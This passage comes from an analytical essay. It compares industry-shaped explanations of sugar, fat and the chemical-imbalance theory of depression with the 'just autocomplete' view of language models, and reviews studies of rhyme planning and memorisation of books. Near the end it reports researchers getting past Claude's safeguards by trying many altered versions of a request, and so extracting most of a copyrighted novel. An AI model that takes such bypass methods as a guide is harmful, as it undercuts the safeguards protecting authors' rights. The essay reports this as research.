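Kearns and Glantz had been much bolder in public. In the UCSF release, Kearns said that the review had helped shape public opinion and scientists' views of how to evaluate dietary risks. Glantz told *The New York Times* that the industry had been able to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". Johns and Oppenheimer quoted such remarks in their reply and said that authors are responsible for their words wherever they appear. This seems fair, since far more people read newspapers than the journal.

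The evidence for the bolder claim is thin. The foundation did cite the review in pamphlets for policymakers, but the main advice against fat came before the review, and the government's goals ten years after it included cutting sugar. The industry also did not get the sales it hoped for. *Don't scapegoat Big Sugar* (2016), a Los Angeles Times article by the science journalist Nina Teicholz, cites government estimates that consumption of beet and cane sugar fell 38 percent between 1970 and 2005. Total sweetener consumption rose 19 percent because manufacturers turned to corn syrup, and vegetable oil consumption rose 91 percent. Teicholz wrote a book defending dietary fat, but her figures count against a simple story in which the sugar industry planned the low-fat era and profited from it. They can't show what would have happened without the review.

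Another of the foundation's projects is closer to what the tobacco companies did. In *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (2017), Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz report that the foundation funded rat experiments suggesting that gut bacteria help sucrose raise triglycerides, and that sucrose might be associated with bladder cancer. The foundation ended the funding and never disclosed the findings. They were preliminary and might not have applied to people, so publishing them might have changed little. But the sponsor decided what other scientists could see, and prior beliefs at Harvard can't explain that decision.

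The story of the review has itself become a popular explanation, and some retellings exaggerate it. Reason's *Drafter of U.S. Dietary Goals Was Bribed by Big Sugar* called the fee for the review a bribe. Glantz once summed up the industry's attitude for a reporter as "Here are some papers we're really unhappy with. Deal with them". *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk* (2026), a medical review, presents those words as the industry's instructions to the Harvard researchers. It acknowledges that some historians reject the conspiracy, but says the practical result was the same regardless of intent, a claim those historians dispute.

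### Industry money in studies of drinks

One review cannot show how often sponsors get the conclusions they want. In *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007) compared the funding and conclusions of 206 articles, published from 1999 to 2003, that drew conclusions about health from research on soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the researchers rated each conclusion as favourable, neutral or unfavourable without knowing who had paid, and a third classified the funders without knowing the conclusions. Otherwise, a rater who knew that a soft drink company had paid for a study might have read its conclusion more harshly.

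The clearest result came from the 35 trials in which researchers gave people a drink, or exposed human tissue to it, and measured the effect. None of the 16 trials funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the 19 (37 percent) with no industry funding. Across all article types, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high with full industry funding as with none, after adjustment for year, type of drink and authors' conflicts of interest. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.27 to 45.73, so the true effect could be small or very large. The study relied on what authors declared, and 95 of the 206 articles named no funder.

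As with the reviews of passive smoking, Lesser and colleagues could not tell whether funding had influenced the scientists or companies had funded only studies whose results they expected to like. Companies may also have held back unfavorable results. Some evidence points to selective funding, as every article funded entirely by industry was about a product the sponsor had a commercial stake in.

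They also answer the objection that every scientist has biases. They argue that personal biases tend to cancel out across a large field, because some researchers build careers on a theory and others on refuting it, whereas financial interests bias research in the same direction year after year. That is often true, but in the mid-1960s most leading nutritionists shared the same view of fat, so their personal biases did not cancel out, and the sugar industry could find respected allies without converting anyone.

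### Paying for a view and creating it

Evidence that an industry paid a scientist does not prove that it changed the scientist's mind, but the industry may still be at fault even if the scientist was sincere. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) shows how funding can mislead a whole field without corrupting anyone in it.

Their example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors prescribed in the hope of preventing fatal heart attacks. Some researchers tested whether patients lived longer, and others tested only whether the heartbeat became regular, which was quicker and cheaper. Drug companies funded the second group generously, though its members had held their views before the companies hired them. Those researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard. In 1989 a large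 trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps more than a hundred thousand.

Holman and Bruner then built a simulation in which money cannot affect anyone's beliefs directly. Twenty scientists choose between a drug that succeeds 45 percent of the time and no treatment, which succeeds 50 percent of the time. Each tests whichever option looks better and updates on the results, including those of colleagues. Their methods differ, so the drug looks better in some hands than it really is, and a company pays for extra trials by the scientists whose methods flatter it most. New scientists copy the methods of established ones. A scientist k who runs Eₖ trials per round is copied with probability

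Eₖ / ΣE,

where ΣE is the total number of trials that all the established scientists run. Extra trials therefore buy influence over colleagues now and over the next generation later. Even modest funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better option. When all the scientists used the same method, the company had nothing to select and the effect disappeared.

The philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall apply this idea to the sugar case in Zócalo Public Square, arguing that paying people who already blamed fat was a way to shape the evidence. Their argument works well for a long programme of grants, but it is weak for a single $6,500 review in a field that already leaned towards blaming fat. The industry's wider spending is therefore more relevant. Neurath says that from 1944 the industry also funded Ancel Keys, one of the most prominent scientists to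 blame fat. But the National Dairy Council, against its own interest, paid for key studies behind the theory that fat was to blame, and no one has worked out how much of the theory's success depended on either industry's money.

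## Drug makers and the "chemical imbalance" explanation of depression

From the late 1980s, drug companies sold a new generation of antidepressants by telling customers that a chemical imbalance in the brain causes depression and that the drugs correct it. Of the three older cases, this one is the closest to AI because the companies gave customers a simple explanation of how the product worked, which specialists knew was incomplete. The tobacco and sugar industries were instead responding to charges that their products did harm.

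### What psychiatrists proposed in the 1960s

Serotonin, norepinephrine and dopamine are monoamines, a group of chemicals that nerve cells use to signal to one another. The monoamine hypothesis holds that too little monoamine signalling causes depression. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* (2026) traces the hypothesis to observations of drugs in the 1950s. Reserpine, which depletes monoamines, seemed to make patients depressed, while early antidepressants that raised monoamine activity relieved depression.

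The American psychiatrist Joseph Schildkraut set out a version of the explanation based on norepinephrine in 1965, and wrote that the available data could neither confirm nor rule it out. The British psychiatrist Alec Coppen proposed serotonin in a 1967 review. Jauhar, Cowen and Browning (2023), in *Fifty years on*, note that Coppen's review also discussed other possible causes, including excess cortisol, and that nobody could then study the chemistry of a living brain directly.

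Later tests gave little support to the idea that low serotonin causes depression. Lacasse and Leo (2005) report in *Serotonin and Depression* that studies of serotonin's breakdown product in spinal fluid were small and contradictory, and that lowering people's serotonin did not consistently make them depressed. Large doses of tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, did not relieve depression.

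The effects of antidepressants sustained the chemical imbalance explanation. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as Prozac and Zoloft, block the protein that clears serotonin from the gap between nerve cells, so more of it stays there. Proponents argue that if this helps patients, they must have had too little serotonin. Lacasse and Leo reply that aspirin cures headaches, but nobody thinks a shortage of aspirin causes them. They also point out that bupropion, an antidepressant with little effect on serotonin, worked as well as an SSRI in a randomised trial.

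### How the advertisements used "may"

Schroder, Tovey and colleagues (2025), in *Where do "chemical imbalance" beliefs come from?*, charted how often the phrase "chemical imbalance" appears in Google's collection of digitised books. Its frequency barely changed after Schildkraut's paper or the experiments of the following decade, but rose steeply once SSRIs arrived. They conclude that marketing did more than discovery to popularise the phrase. The timing fits, although a successful new drug would have led people to write about brain chemistry even without advertisements.

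The United States lets companies advertise prescription drugs directly to patients. Scientific American Mind's *Is Depression Just Bad Chemistry?* reproduces a Pfizer commercial for Zoloft. The commercial acknowledged that the cause of depression is unknown, then said that depression "may be related to an imbalance of natural chemicals between nerve cells" and that "Prescription Zoloft works to correct this imbalance."

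The commercial first suggests only that depression may involve a chemical imbalance, then says Zoloft corrects "this imbalance," as if it were known to exist. Anyone who accepts the second claim has also accepted that there is an imbalance. A consistent version would have said that if depression involves an imbalance, Zoloft might correct it, but that would sell fewer pills. Pfizer could defend the first sentence as cautious even if viewers came away believing the second.

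Other companies used similar wording. In a 1998 advertisement, Prozac's maker said that serotonin "may drop" in depression and offered the drug "to help bring serotonin levels closer to normal". Paxil's maker said its drug could "help restore the balance of serotonin". Both claims imply that the patient has lost a normal level of serotonin, but scientists have never established a normal level.

Lacasse and Leo compared such advertisements with the research literature and found none that described the limits of the evidence. They also wrote that no peer-reviewed article could be accurately cited as direct support for a serotonin deficiency in any mental disorder. This is a slight overstatement, because a 2004 brain-imaging study had suggested that unmedicated depressed patients make less serotonin. But one such study fell far short of establishing a deficiency, which many viewers of the advertisements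 would have taken as fact.

Lacasse asked several companies for their evidence. According to Psychiatric Times' *Chemical Imbalance Oversimplification or Metaphor*, the companies answered that because the drug works on serotonin, a patient who responds must have had an imbalance. By that reasoning, a patient who does not respond must have had some other problem, so no patient could be evidence against the claim. In HealthDay's *Debate Simmers Over Popular Antidepressant Ad Claims*, a Pfizer spokesman said that only a minority of physicians questioned the chemical imbalance, and that the role of the drugs in treating depression was "well-accepted and documented". The second point is about whether the drugs work, not whether patients have a chemical imbalance.

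Journalists repeated the explanation too. For *The Media and the Chemical Imbalance Theory of Depression* (2007), Leo and Lacasse asked reporters who had stated it as fact for their evidence. Psychiatrists and a drug company were among those who replied, and some of the sources they offered explicitly rejected the theory.

### What the regulators did

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve drug advertisements in advance, but it can act against misleading ones. Under federal rules, an advertisement may be misleading if it claims a drug works in a way that experts do not generally regard as established, unless it discloses this and explains the limits of the evidence. Paxil's FDA-approved label said only that the drug's benefit "is presumed to be linked" to serotonin activity, and it mentioned no deficiency. The rule therefore seems to apply directly to the advertisements.

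Between 1997 and 2005, the FDA sent antidepressant makers ten warning letters, none of them about chemical imbalance claims. Lacasse had been writing to the agency since 2002 and had received one substantive reply. In it, an FDA reviewer explained that such statements described the mechanism to the part of the public "that functions at no higher than a 6th grade reading level". One reviewer's e-mail is not agency policy, and the reasoning is poor because "Scientists don't know what causes depression" is just as easy to read.

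The agency did act against these advertisements for other reasons. In May 2005 the FDA told Pfizer to stop running a Zoloft advertisement from *The New York Times* magazine because it left out the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The FDA did not discuss the drug's mechanism in its letter. A missing suicide warning is more urgent than a misleading explanation, so the priority was reasonable, but it does not account for years of inaction on the complaint about the drug's mechanism. Ireland's regulator went further and barred GlaxoSmithKline from claiming, even in patient leaflets, that paroxetine (Paxil) corrects a chemical imbalance.

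### Did psychiatrists teach it?

Ronald Pies, a psychiatrist and former editor of *Psychiatric Times*, has made the best-known defence of the profession. In *Debunking the Two Chemical Imbalance Myths, Again*, Pies (2019) blames the drug companies for the simple "chemical imbalance" explanation and argues that psychiatry never endorsed it in its journals, standard textbooks or official pronouncements. He concedes that many psychiatrists in the 1980s and 1990s promoted a monoamine hypothesis of mood disorders and gave serotonin too much weight. But he says there was never a theory that chemical imbalances cause mental illness in general. In *The Serotonin Fixation*, a reply to critics in *Psychiatric Times*, Pies and George Dawson add that Dawson searched 30 years of psychopharmacology textbooks and found no reference to a "chemical imbalance theory" of mental illness.

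Some textbooks support Pies. The American Psychiatric Association's own textbook stated in 1999 and again in 2003 that further experience had "not confirmed the monoamine depletion hypothesis". But a search for "chemical imbalance theory" would miss books that endorsed the idea under its technical name. Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022) say in *The serotonin theory of depression* that leading English-language textbooks still gave the serotonin theory qualified support. Schroder and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis that found simplistic chemical imbalance explanations in college textbooks on abnormal psychology, though Pies could fairly answer that psychiatrists are not responsible for those.

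The profession's public statements are harder to defend. Lacasse and Leo collected examples in *Antidepressants and the Chemical Imbalance Theory of Depression* (2015). Nada Stotland, who later became president of the American Psychiatric Association, told readers of *Family Circle* magazine in 2001 that antidepressants "restore brain chemistry to normal". The prominent psychiatrist Charles Nemeroff said in 2007 that depressed patients have "truly a real deficiency of serotonin". Pies answers that a dozen quotations cannot represent the views of more than 30,000 American psychiatrists. That is a reasonable reply about individuals, but Lacasse and Leo also quote a statement that is an official pronouncement by Pies's own standard. A leaflet that the association gave to patients in 2005 said that doctors may prescribe antidepressants "to correct imbalances in the levels of chemicals in the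 brain".

Lacasse and Leo suspect that industry money discouraged academic psychiatrists from objecting to the chemical imbalance explanation, much as the funding effect shapes published research. They note that Pies had received funding from drug companies, but stress that they are not accusing him of anything. They have no measure of how much the money mattered.

### The 2022 review and the objections to it

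In July 2022, Joanna Moncrieff of University College London and five colleagues published an umbrella review, a review of existing reviews. They found 17 large studies and reviews covering the six lines of research that people most often cite for the serotonin theory, and rated how certain the evidence was in each line. The table combines the two genetic lines.

| What researchers examined | What low serotonin would predict | What the review found | Certainty |
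| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serotonin and its breakdown product in blood or spinal fluid | Lower levels in depressed people | No association with depression; antidepressant users had lower serotonin in the blood | Moderate |
| A receptor that can restrain serotonin release | More of it | No difference, or less of it | Very low |
| The transporter protein that clears serotonin away | More of it | Somewhat less in some brain areas | Very low |
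| Drinks that cut the supply of tryptophan | Lower mood | No effect in most healthy volunteers; a small drop in 75 people with a family history of depression | Very low |
| A variant of the transporter gene, alone or combined with stress | More depression in carriers | No link in the two best studies, the larger of which covered 115,257 people | High |

Moncrieff and colleagues concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that lower serotonin causes depression or accompanies it. The conclusion is sound as a statement of what researchers have proved, but it doesn't show that serotonin has nothing to do with depression. The review's certainty was high only for the genetic studies, which are the least direct test of serotonin activity in the brain. The imaging and depletion studies test it more directly, but most were small and confounded by past antidepressant use.

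Jauhar, Arnone and 33 colleagues (2023) published the main objection, *A leaky umbrella has little value*. They argue that the review rated evidence using criteria it had devised itself and added after registering its plan. They also object to its reading of the imaging studies. Most receptors of the type in the table sit on the receiving cell, so having fewer of them could mean weaker serotonin signalling, the opposite of what the review inferred.

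Jauhar and colleagues' most substantial point is about tryptophan depletion. In people who had recovered from depression and were taking no antidepressants, cutting tryptophan lowered mood by 1.9 standard deviations, or about 1.1 without one outlying study. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large. Moncrieff and colleagues list the 1.9 figure in a table, but write in the text that people diagnosed with depression showed only "slightly greater mood reduction" overall. Jauhar and colleagues are right that this understates the result, although it rests on 97 participants and several of the studies came from the same group. Jauhar and colleagues also cite lower tryptophan in the blood of depressed people, but depression could cause this, since it often reduces appetite.

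Both sides had positions to defend. Moncrieff had published a book called *The Myth of the Chemical Cure* in 2008, and the affiliations on the reply include the drug makers Lundbeck and Intra-Cellular Therapies. But the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jauhar and colleagues conclude that serotonin has a role in people who are depressed or vulnerable to depression, and that the serotonin system looks disturbed, but they do not claim that depressed people in general have a shortage that a pill corrects. Möller and Falkai (2023), in *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?*, wrote that the review's critical findings "come as no surprise", but many patients were astonished, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *The serotonin theory of depression*.

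### Whether the drugs work is a separate question

Researchers can find out whether an antidepressant works without knowing its mechanism, by comparing patients who take it with patients who take a placebo. *Rethinking Serotonin in Depression* (Sheppert, 2026) reports that SSRIs do modestly better than placebo on average, with the benefit concentrated in people with severe depression. Patients helped by an SSRI have no reason to doubt that it helped them just because the chemical imbalance explanation was wrong.

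Some critics and defenders of the serotonin theory have treated evidence about whether antidepressants work as evidence about whether the theory is true. Lacasse and Leo used weak trial results to argue against the theory, citing an analysis in which placebos reproduced about 80 percent of the response to antidepressants. But a drug can work poorly even when the theory behind it is right. Jauhar and colleagues argued in the other direction, saying that the proven efficacy of SSRIs "lends credibility" to their view of serotonin. Drug companies had relied on a stronger form of this inference from treatment to cause.

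### How many people believed it, and who convinced them

Moncrieff and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that at least 80 percent of the public think science has established that a chemical imbalance causes depression. The figure depends heavily on how the question is worded. Schroder and colleagues asked students who had heard the explanation to rate it on a four-point scale, from "definitely not a reason" to "definitely a reason", and only 40 percent chose one of the top two points.

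Pescosolido, Martin and colleagues, in *A Disease Like Any Other?* (2010), compared Americans' answers to the same survey in 1996 and 2006. The share who attributed major depression to neurobiological causes rose from 54 to 67 percent. During that decade, drug makers advertised SSRIs heavily and public health campaigns promoted a biomedical view of mental illness. The survey cannot separate the effects of the two.

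Schroder and colleagues studied which sources persuade people by surveying 1,755 attentive undergraduates at three American universities in 2022 and 2023. Of these students, 73 percent had heard that a chemical imbalance causes depression. The students wrote down where they had heard it, and the main analysis covered 1,219 of them. Those who named a health worker scored 0.47 points higher on the four-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.65), after adjustment for symptoms, diagnosis, treatment and family history. No other source, including classes, friends, the internet and the media, had a statistically significant effect.

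The students were relying on memory, and the study cannot show causation. Students who already believe in a chemical imbalance may be more likely to remember a doctor mentioning it. Schroder and colleagues reply that the link also held among the 267 students diagnosed with depression. That answers the concern that believers are more likely to seek treatment, but not the problem of memory. A doctor is also more likely than a website to have been talking about the student's own case.

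In one survey that Schroder and colleagues cite, 90 percent of social workers said they used the "chemical imbalance" explanation with patients. The psychiatrist Daniel Carlat told National Public Radio in 2010 that he often told patients they presumably had some deficiency of serotonin, "not because I really believe it" but because patients want to know something. He said drug companies had filled a gap in knowledge with their own version, which then became a reasonable thing for doctors to say. Wayne Goodman, who chaired an FDA advisory committee on psychiatric drugs, could not bring himself to use the serotonin theory with his own patients but called it "a useful metaphor", though patients had no way to tell that it was one.

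### What the belief did to patients

Some doctors defended the explanation as kind, because patients might blame themselves less if their problem was chemical. A 2014 experiment by Kemp, Lickel and Deacon tested this by telling one group of depressed students that they had a confirmed serotonin imbalance. These students blamed themselves just as much as a control group did. Compared with the control group, they were also more pessimistic about recovering and less confident that they could manage their own moods, and they found medication more credible than psychotherapy and expected it to work better. A personal test result from a researcher is far more forceful than a hedged commercial, so the experiment shows the direction of the belief's effects but not how large they would be after an advertisement.

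Biological explanations also failed to reduce stigma as hoped. Pescosolido and colleagues found no significant fall between 1996 and 2006 in Americans' wish to keep their distance from people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence. People who accepted a neurobiological explanation were more likely to support treatment, but in most comparisons they showed about as much stigma as other people, and in the rest they were more rejecting.

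Chemical imbalance claims largely disappeared from advertisements between the mid-2000s and 2015, and companies began saying that drugs "affect" neurotransmitters. Lacasse and Leo don't know why, but they note that patents on most of the best-selling SSRIs had expired, and that as far as they knew the FDA had never sent a warning letter on the subject. In a 2007 study, most college students said they had learned the explanation from drug advertisements. When Schroder and colleagues surveyed students in 2022 and 2023, the students most often said they had heard it in class.

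## “Just autocomplete”: a critics' phrase and a company defence

Drug companies simplified an explanation of depression to sell a product, but "just autocomplete" began as a criticism by academics who thought that AI companies and the public were overrating language models. Some of the people it was aimed at now use versions of it themselves. Investors use one to argue against regulation, and developers use another to argue that their models contain no copies of anyone's work.

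The idea of predicting language is much older than this dispute. *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, a review of two recent books on AI, traces it to 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon studied how well people could guess the next letter of a text. They guessed well because they knew a lot about English.

### From "stochastic parrots" to *The AI Con*

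The best-known critical version comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means random). Emily Bender is a linguist, and Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team when they wrote the paper. They argued that language pairs form with meaning, but a model is trained only on form and so has no access to meaning. In their view, readers supply the meaning themselves, because people look for an intention behind any fluent text. Bender and her colleagues called a language model "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

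Critics meant the phrase as a warning. Models absorb prejudices from web text, and developers use more text than they can document. Readers may also trust a fluent answer that nobody is accountable for.

The description was a fair account of how developers had trained the models of the time, such as GPT-3. The conclusion that such a system cannot contain any model of the world was less justified, because training does not specify what the weights end up computing.

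Google, which builds language models, did not want its employees' names on the paper. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru nine days before a conference accepted the paper, because she refused to remove her name. According to the Wikipedia article *Stochastic parrot*, Google said that it had accepted Gebru's resignation, and the head of its AI division said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication".

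Shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reads this as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined OpenAI's claims. The joke implies that calling a model a predictor doesn't belittle it if people also work by prediction, but the tweet gives no evidence that they do. By early 2023, "stochastic parrot" was a stock complaint. Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, listed it and "glorified autocomplete" among the things that angry critics were saying about OpenAI's models.

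Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna took the argument to a wider public in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which calls chatbots "souped-up autocomplete". In *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, an interview with Jaffe, they described "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term that attracts investors and hides automation. They suggest asking what goes into a system, what comes out, how it was evaluated and whose labour it uses. These are good questions whether or not the autocomplete description is right.

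In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models are "impressive probability gadgets" (quoted on the blog jsr6720). Harper said they write without thinking, by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Harper also allowed that the technology might be remarkable and might transform the world (Briefly, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent*), but people who repeat the phrase often leave this out.

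### What a raw text predictor does

Kelsey Piper's 2026 reply to Harper in The Argument calls such descriptions "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for accurate-sounding claims about climate that mislead educated readers. Its main example is GPT-2's invented continuation of "who was the president in 1880", described in the first section. On the web, those words are probably part of a sentence about some person, so more detail about that person is more likely to follow than a name.

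Piper then added the instruction "answer in iambic pentameter". GPT-2 treated this as more text to continue and produced a family history in which a Mrs. Taylor dies in 1899 and buries an old question among old documents. Given the same request, a current chatbot wrote a clumsy poem that correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes as president.

This is a vivid demonstration but a poor experiment, because it changes two things at once. GPT-2 lacks post-training and, as Piper concedes, is tiny by current standards. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT made a fairer comparison. People preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Post-training therefore matters a great deal to how useful a model is, but the test measured people's preferences and gives little evidence of where the model's knowledge comes from.

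One of Piper's readers objected that language models remain "next token predictors" from start to finish, arguing that later training only changes the probabilities and that the base model already holds nearly all the information. The stages of training show that the reader and Piper are partly talking about different things.

| Stage | What training rewards | Does the model still learn to predict text? |
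| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | A high probability for the token that came next in existing text | Yes |
| Instruction tuning | The same, on examples of good answers | Yes, but the text is chosen to teach a behaviour |
| Preference training | Answers that people, or a program imitating their judgements, rate highly | No |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable results | Answers that pass a test | No |

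At every stage the program outputs a probability for each possible next token, so the reader is right about the output. Instruction tuning even keeps the same error measure as pretraining, which weakens Piper's use of it as the point where prediction ends. The change comes when models are trained with rewards. A model rewarded for writing code that passes tests has no existing text to match, and its probabilities no longer estimate how often a word follows others in anyone's writing, so saying that it "predicts the next token" means only that it produces one.

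That is a very weak statement, as a little probability theory shows. The probability of any text of n tokens is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. This holds for every process that produces text, including a person typing. A chess program also outputs one move at a time, and nobody concludes that it cannot look ahead. So the fact that a model emits single tokens puts no limit on how it chooses them.

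Another version of the claim does describe a limit. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so, as Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues have argued, it cannot do principled reasoning on its own when a problem needs more calculation than that. Reasoning models partly get around this limit by writing more intermediate steps for harder problems, so they do more calculation before they answer.

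Piper's claim that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from work done after pretraining is also overstated. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already sometimes does, so a base model must already have much of the ability.

### Looking ahead to a rhyme

Researchers can also test whether models plan later words in advance. When Anthropic studied how Claude writes couplets, its researchers found the model preparing the word "rabbit" in advance, as the first section described. They had expected it to write word by word and pick a rhyme only at the end. When they inserted the concept "green", Claude wrote a sensible line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports another test, in which suppressing the pattern for the rhyming sound produced a line ending in "jaguar".

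A result that contradicts its authors' expectations deserves extra weight, even from a company with a stake in it. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that this one rests on a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. They tested 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, using a simpler method. They altered a model's internal state at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme, and the second line usually changed to match. One model had followed "a bird's wing" with a line ending in "true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light", so the words before the rhyme changed too.

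They concluded that this kind of planning is universal. Two other 2026 studies suggest that it is much patchier, mainly because they use a stricter standard of evidence.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes that word and shapes what comes before it. Their simplest test was to have models complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because "accountant" is coming. Among the Qwen-3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the smallest always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion weights usually chose "an". When the researchers switched off the patterns representing "accountant", performance on these sentences fell. In couplets, however, even the larger models they examined seldom planned far ahead. Ameisen works at Anthropic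 and co-wrote the study of Claude, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), so the couplet finding also goes against Ameisen's own interest.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models commit to a rhyme at the line break. They replaced the model's internal state there with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the ending switched to the new rhyme up to 63 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 48 to 78), though they used only five pairs of prompts. The swap had almost no effect in Qwen models with up to 32 billion weights and Llama models with up to 70 billion. Those models carried information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there, and instead used the last word of the first line as they wrote.

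Looking back at a word to rhyme with it takes less foresight than choosing "rabbit" in advance. Some models do choose words in advance, over the length of a line, so the claim that no language model ever does is false. This does not show that models plan over the length of a novel or a software project. Evidence for that has to come from how models behave.

### Models as libraries and markets

Another deflationary account treats models as powerful but not as minds. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, which a buyer can use without understanding how anyone made the goods. A model similarly condenses an enormous amount of human writing, losing some information, and lets people rearrange it.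 Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

On this view, the useful questions are who owns the summary, who supplied the material and whether it makes culture more uniform. Writers want to be paid well and distributors want to pay them little, so the few companies that own the models may take most of the gains. Farrell and colleagues think that comparing AI with print and markets makes it look more important, since both transformed whole societies. But they say that models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that scaling them up will not change this.

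Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and one of the four co-authors, is blunter in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). Shalizi describes a model as a probability distribution fitted to text, and a prompt as a way of selecting which part of the distribution to sample from. Telling a model to be an agent, Shalizi argues, only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi calls apparent reasoning and planning "embers of autoregression"; autoregression is the statistical term for predicting each item in a series from earlier ones. Shalizi thinks worrying about uncontrollable AI makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

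This account explains pretraining very well and later training less well. Shalizi concedes in a footnote that learning from human feedback trains models, to some extent, toward a different distribution from that of the original text. Farrell and colleagues count the feedback as more human knowledge, supplied by tens of thousands of paid raters. That is reasonable for ratings, but much harder to argue when a model learns from its own attempts, checked by a program. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way without giving it human-written reasoning to imitate, although the base model's pretraining text had included plenty.

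A social technology can also act. Bureaucracies, one of their own examples, pursue aims, resist correction and sometimes do things that none of their staff intended. A model whose output runs as commands on a computer can affect that computer whether or not the model has beliefs. Piper told Claude when a video game it was modifying had crashed, and that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop. Claude found the file, read it and fixed the fault. The fix worked even if, as Shalizi could say, the program was only producing what a helpful engineer would have produced.

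### "It is math"

Companies also benefit when people think of models as mere calculation. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, wrote that AI "is math – code – computers", which people build, own and control. He called the idea that it might develop a mind of its own and try to kill people a "superstitious handwave". He also argued that governments should let AI companies build as fast and aggressively as they can.

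Models are mathematics, but that is very little evidence of whether they are dangerous. The software that flies a missile is mathematics too, and nobody thinks that settles how to regulate it. Andreessen's essay describes AI modestly when discussing its dangers, yet it also promises every child an infinitely patient and compassionate AI tutor. Bender and Hanna use similar words to argue for nearly the opposite, more restraint on the industry.

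### Do models store books?

In copyright disputes, developers say that a model learns patterns and does not keep the works it learned from. OpenAI told a Munich court that its models store no specific training data and that their weights only reflect what the models learned from the whole dataset. It also argued that users are responsible for the outputs because their prompts produce them.

Arithmetic supports part of this. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is over 200 tokens for each weight in the version with 70 billion weights. That version cannot hold all of the text word for word, but it could hold some of it, and two studies led by Stanford researchers measured how much.

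In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave open models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was above one half. That is a demanding standard, because the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 percent on average (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5). If it gave each correct token a probability of one half, it would reproduce the passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

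By this measure, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorised 42 percent of the first *Harry Potter* novel, but only 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 novel by Richard Kadrey. The models had not memorised most of the books Cooper and colleagues tested. Models probably memorise more of widely quoted books because sentences from those books appear many times in the training data.

Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and two colleagues then tested commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, they recovered long, nearly verbatim passages amounting to 76.8 percent of the book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet yielded 95.8 percent, but only after they bypassed its safeguards by trying many altered versions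 of the request. GPT-4.1 yielded 4 percent before it refused to continue.

The developers' statement is accurate for most books but wrong for some famous ones. Safeguards explain part of the difference between products, and a model that refuses to recite a book may still have it stored in its weights.

### What the courts decided

Courts have mostly ruled on narrower questions than whether models memorise, and all the rulings below come from trial courts.

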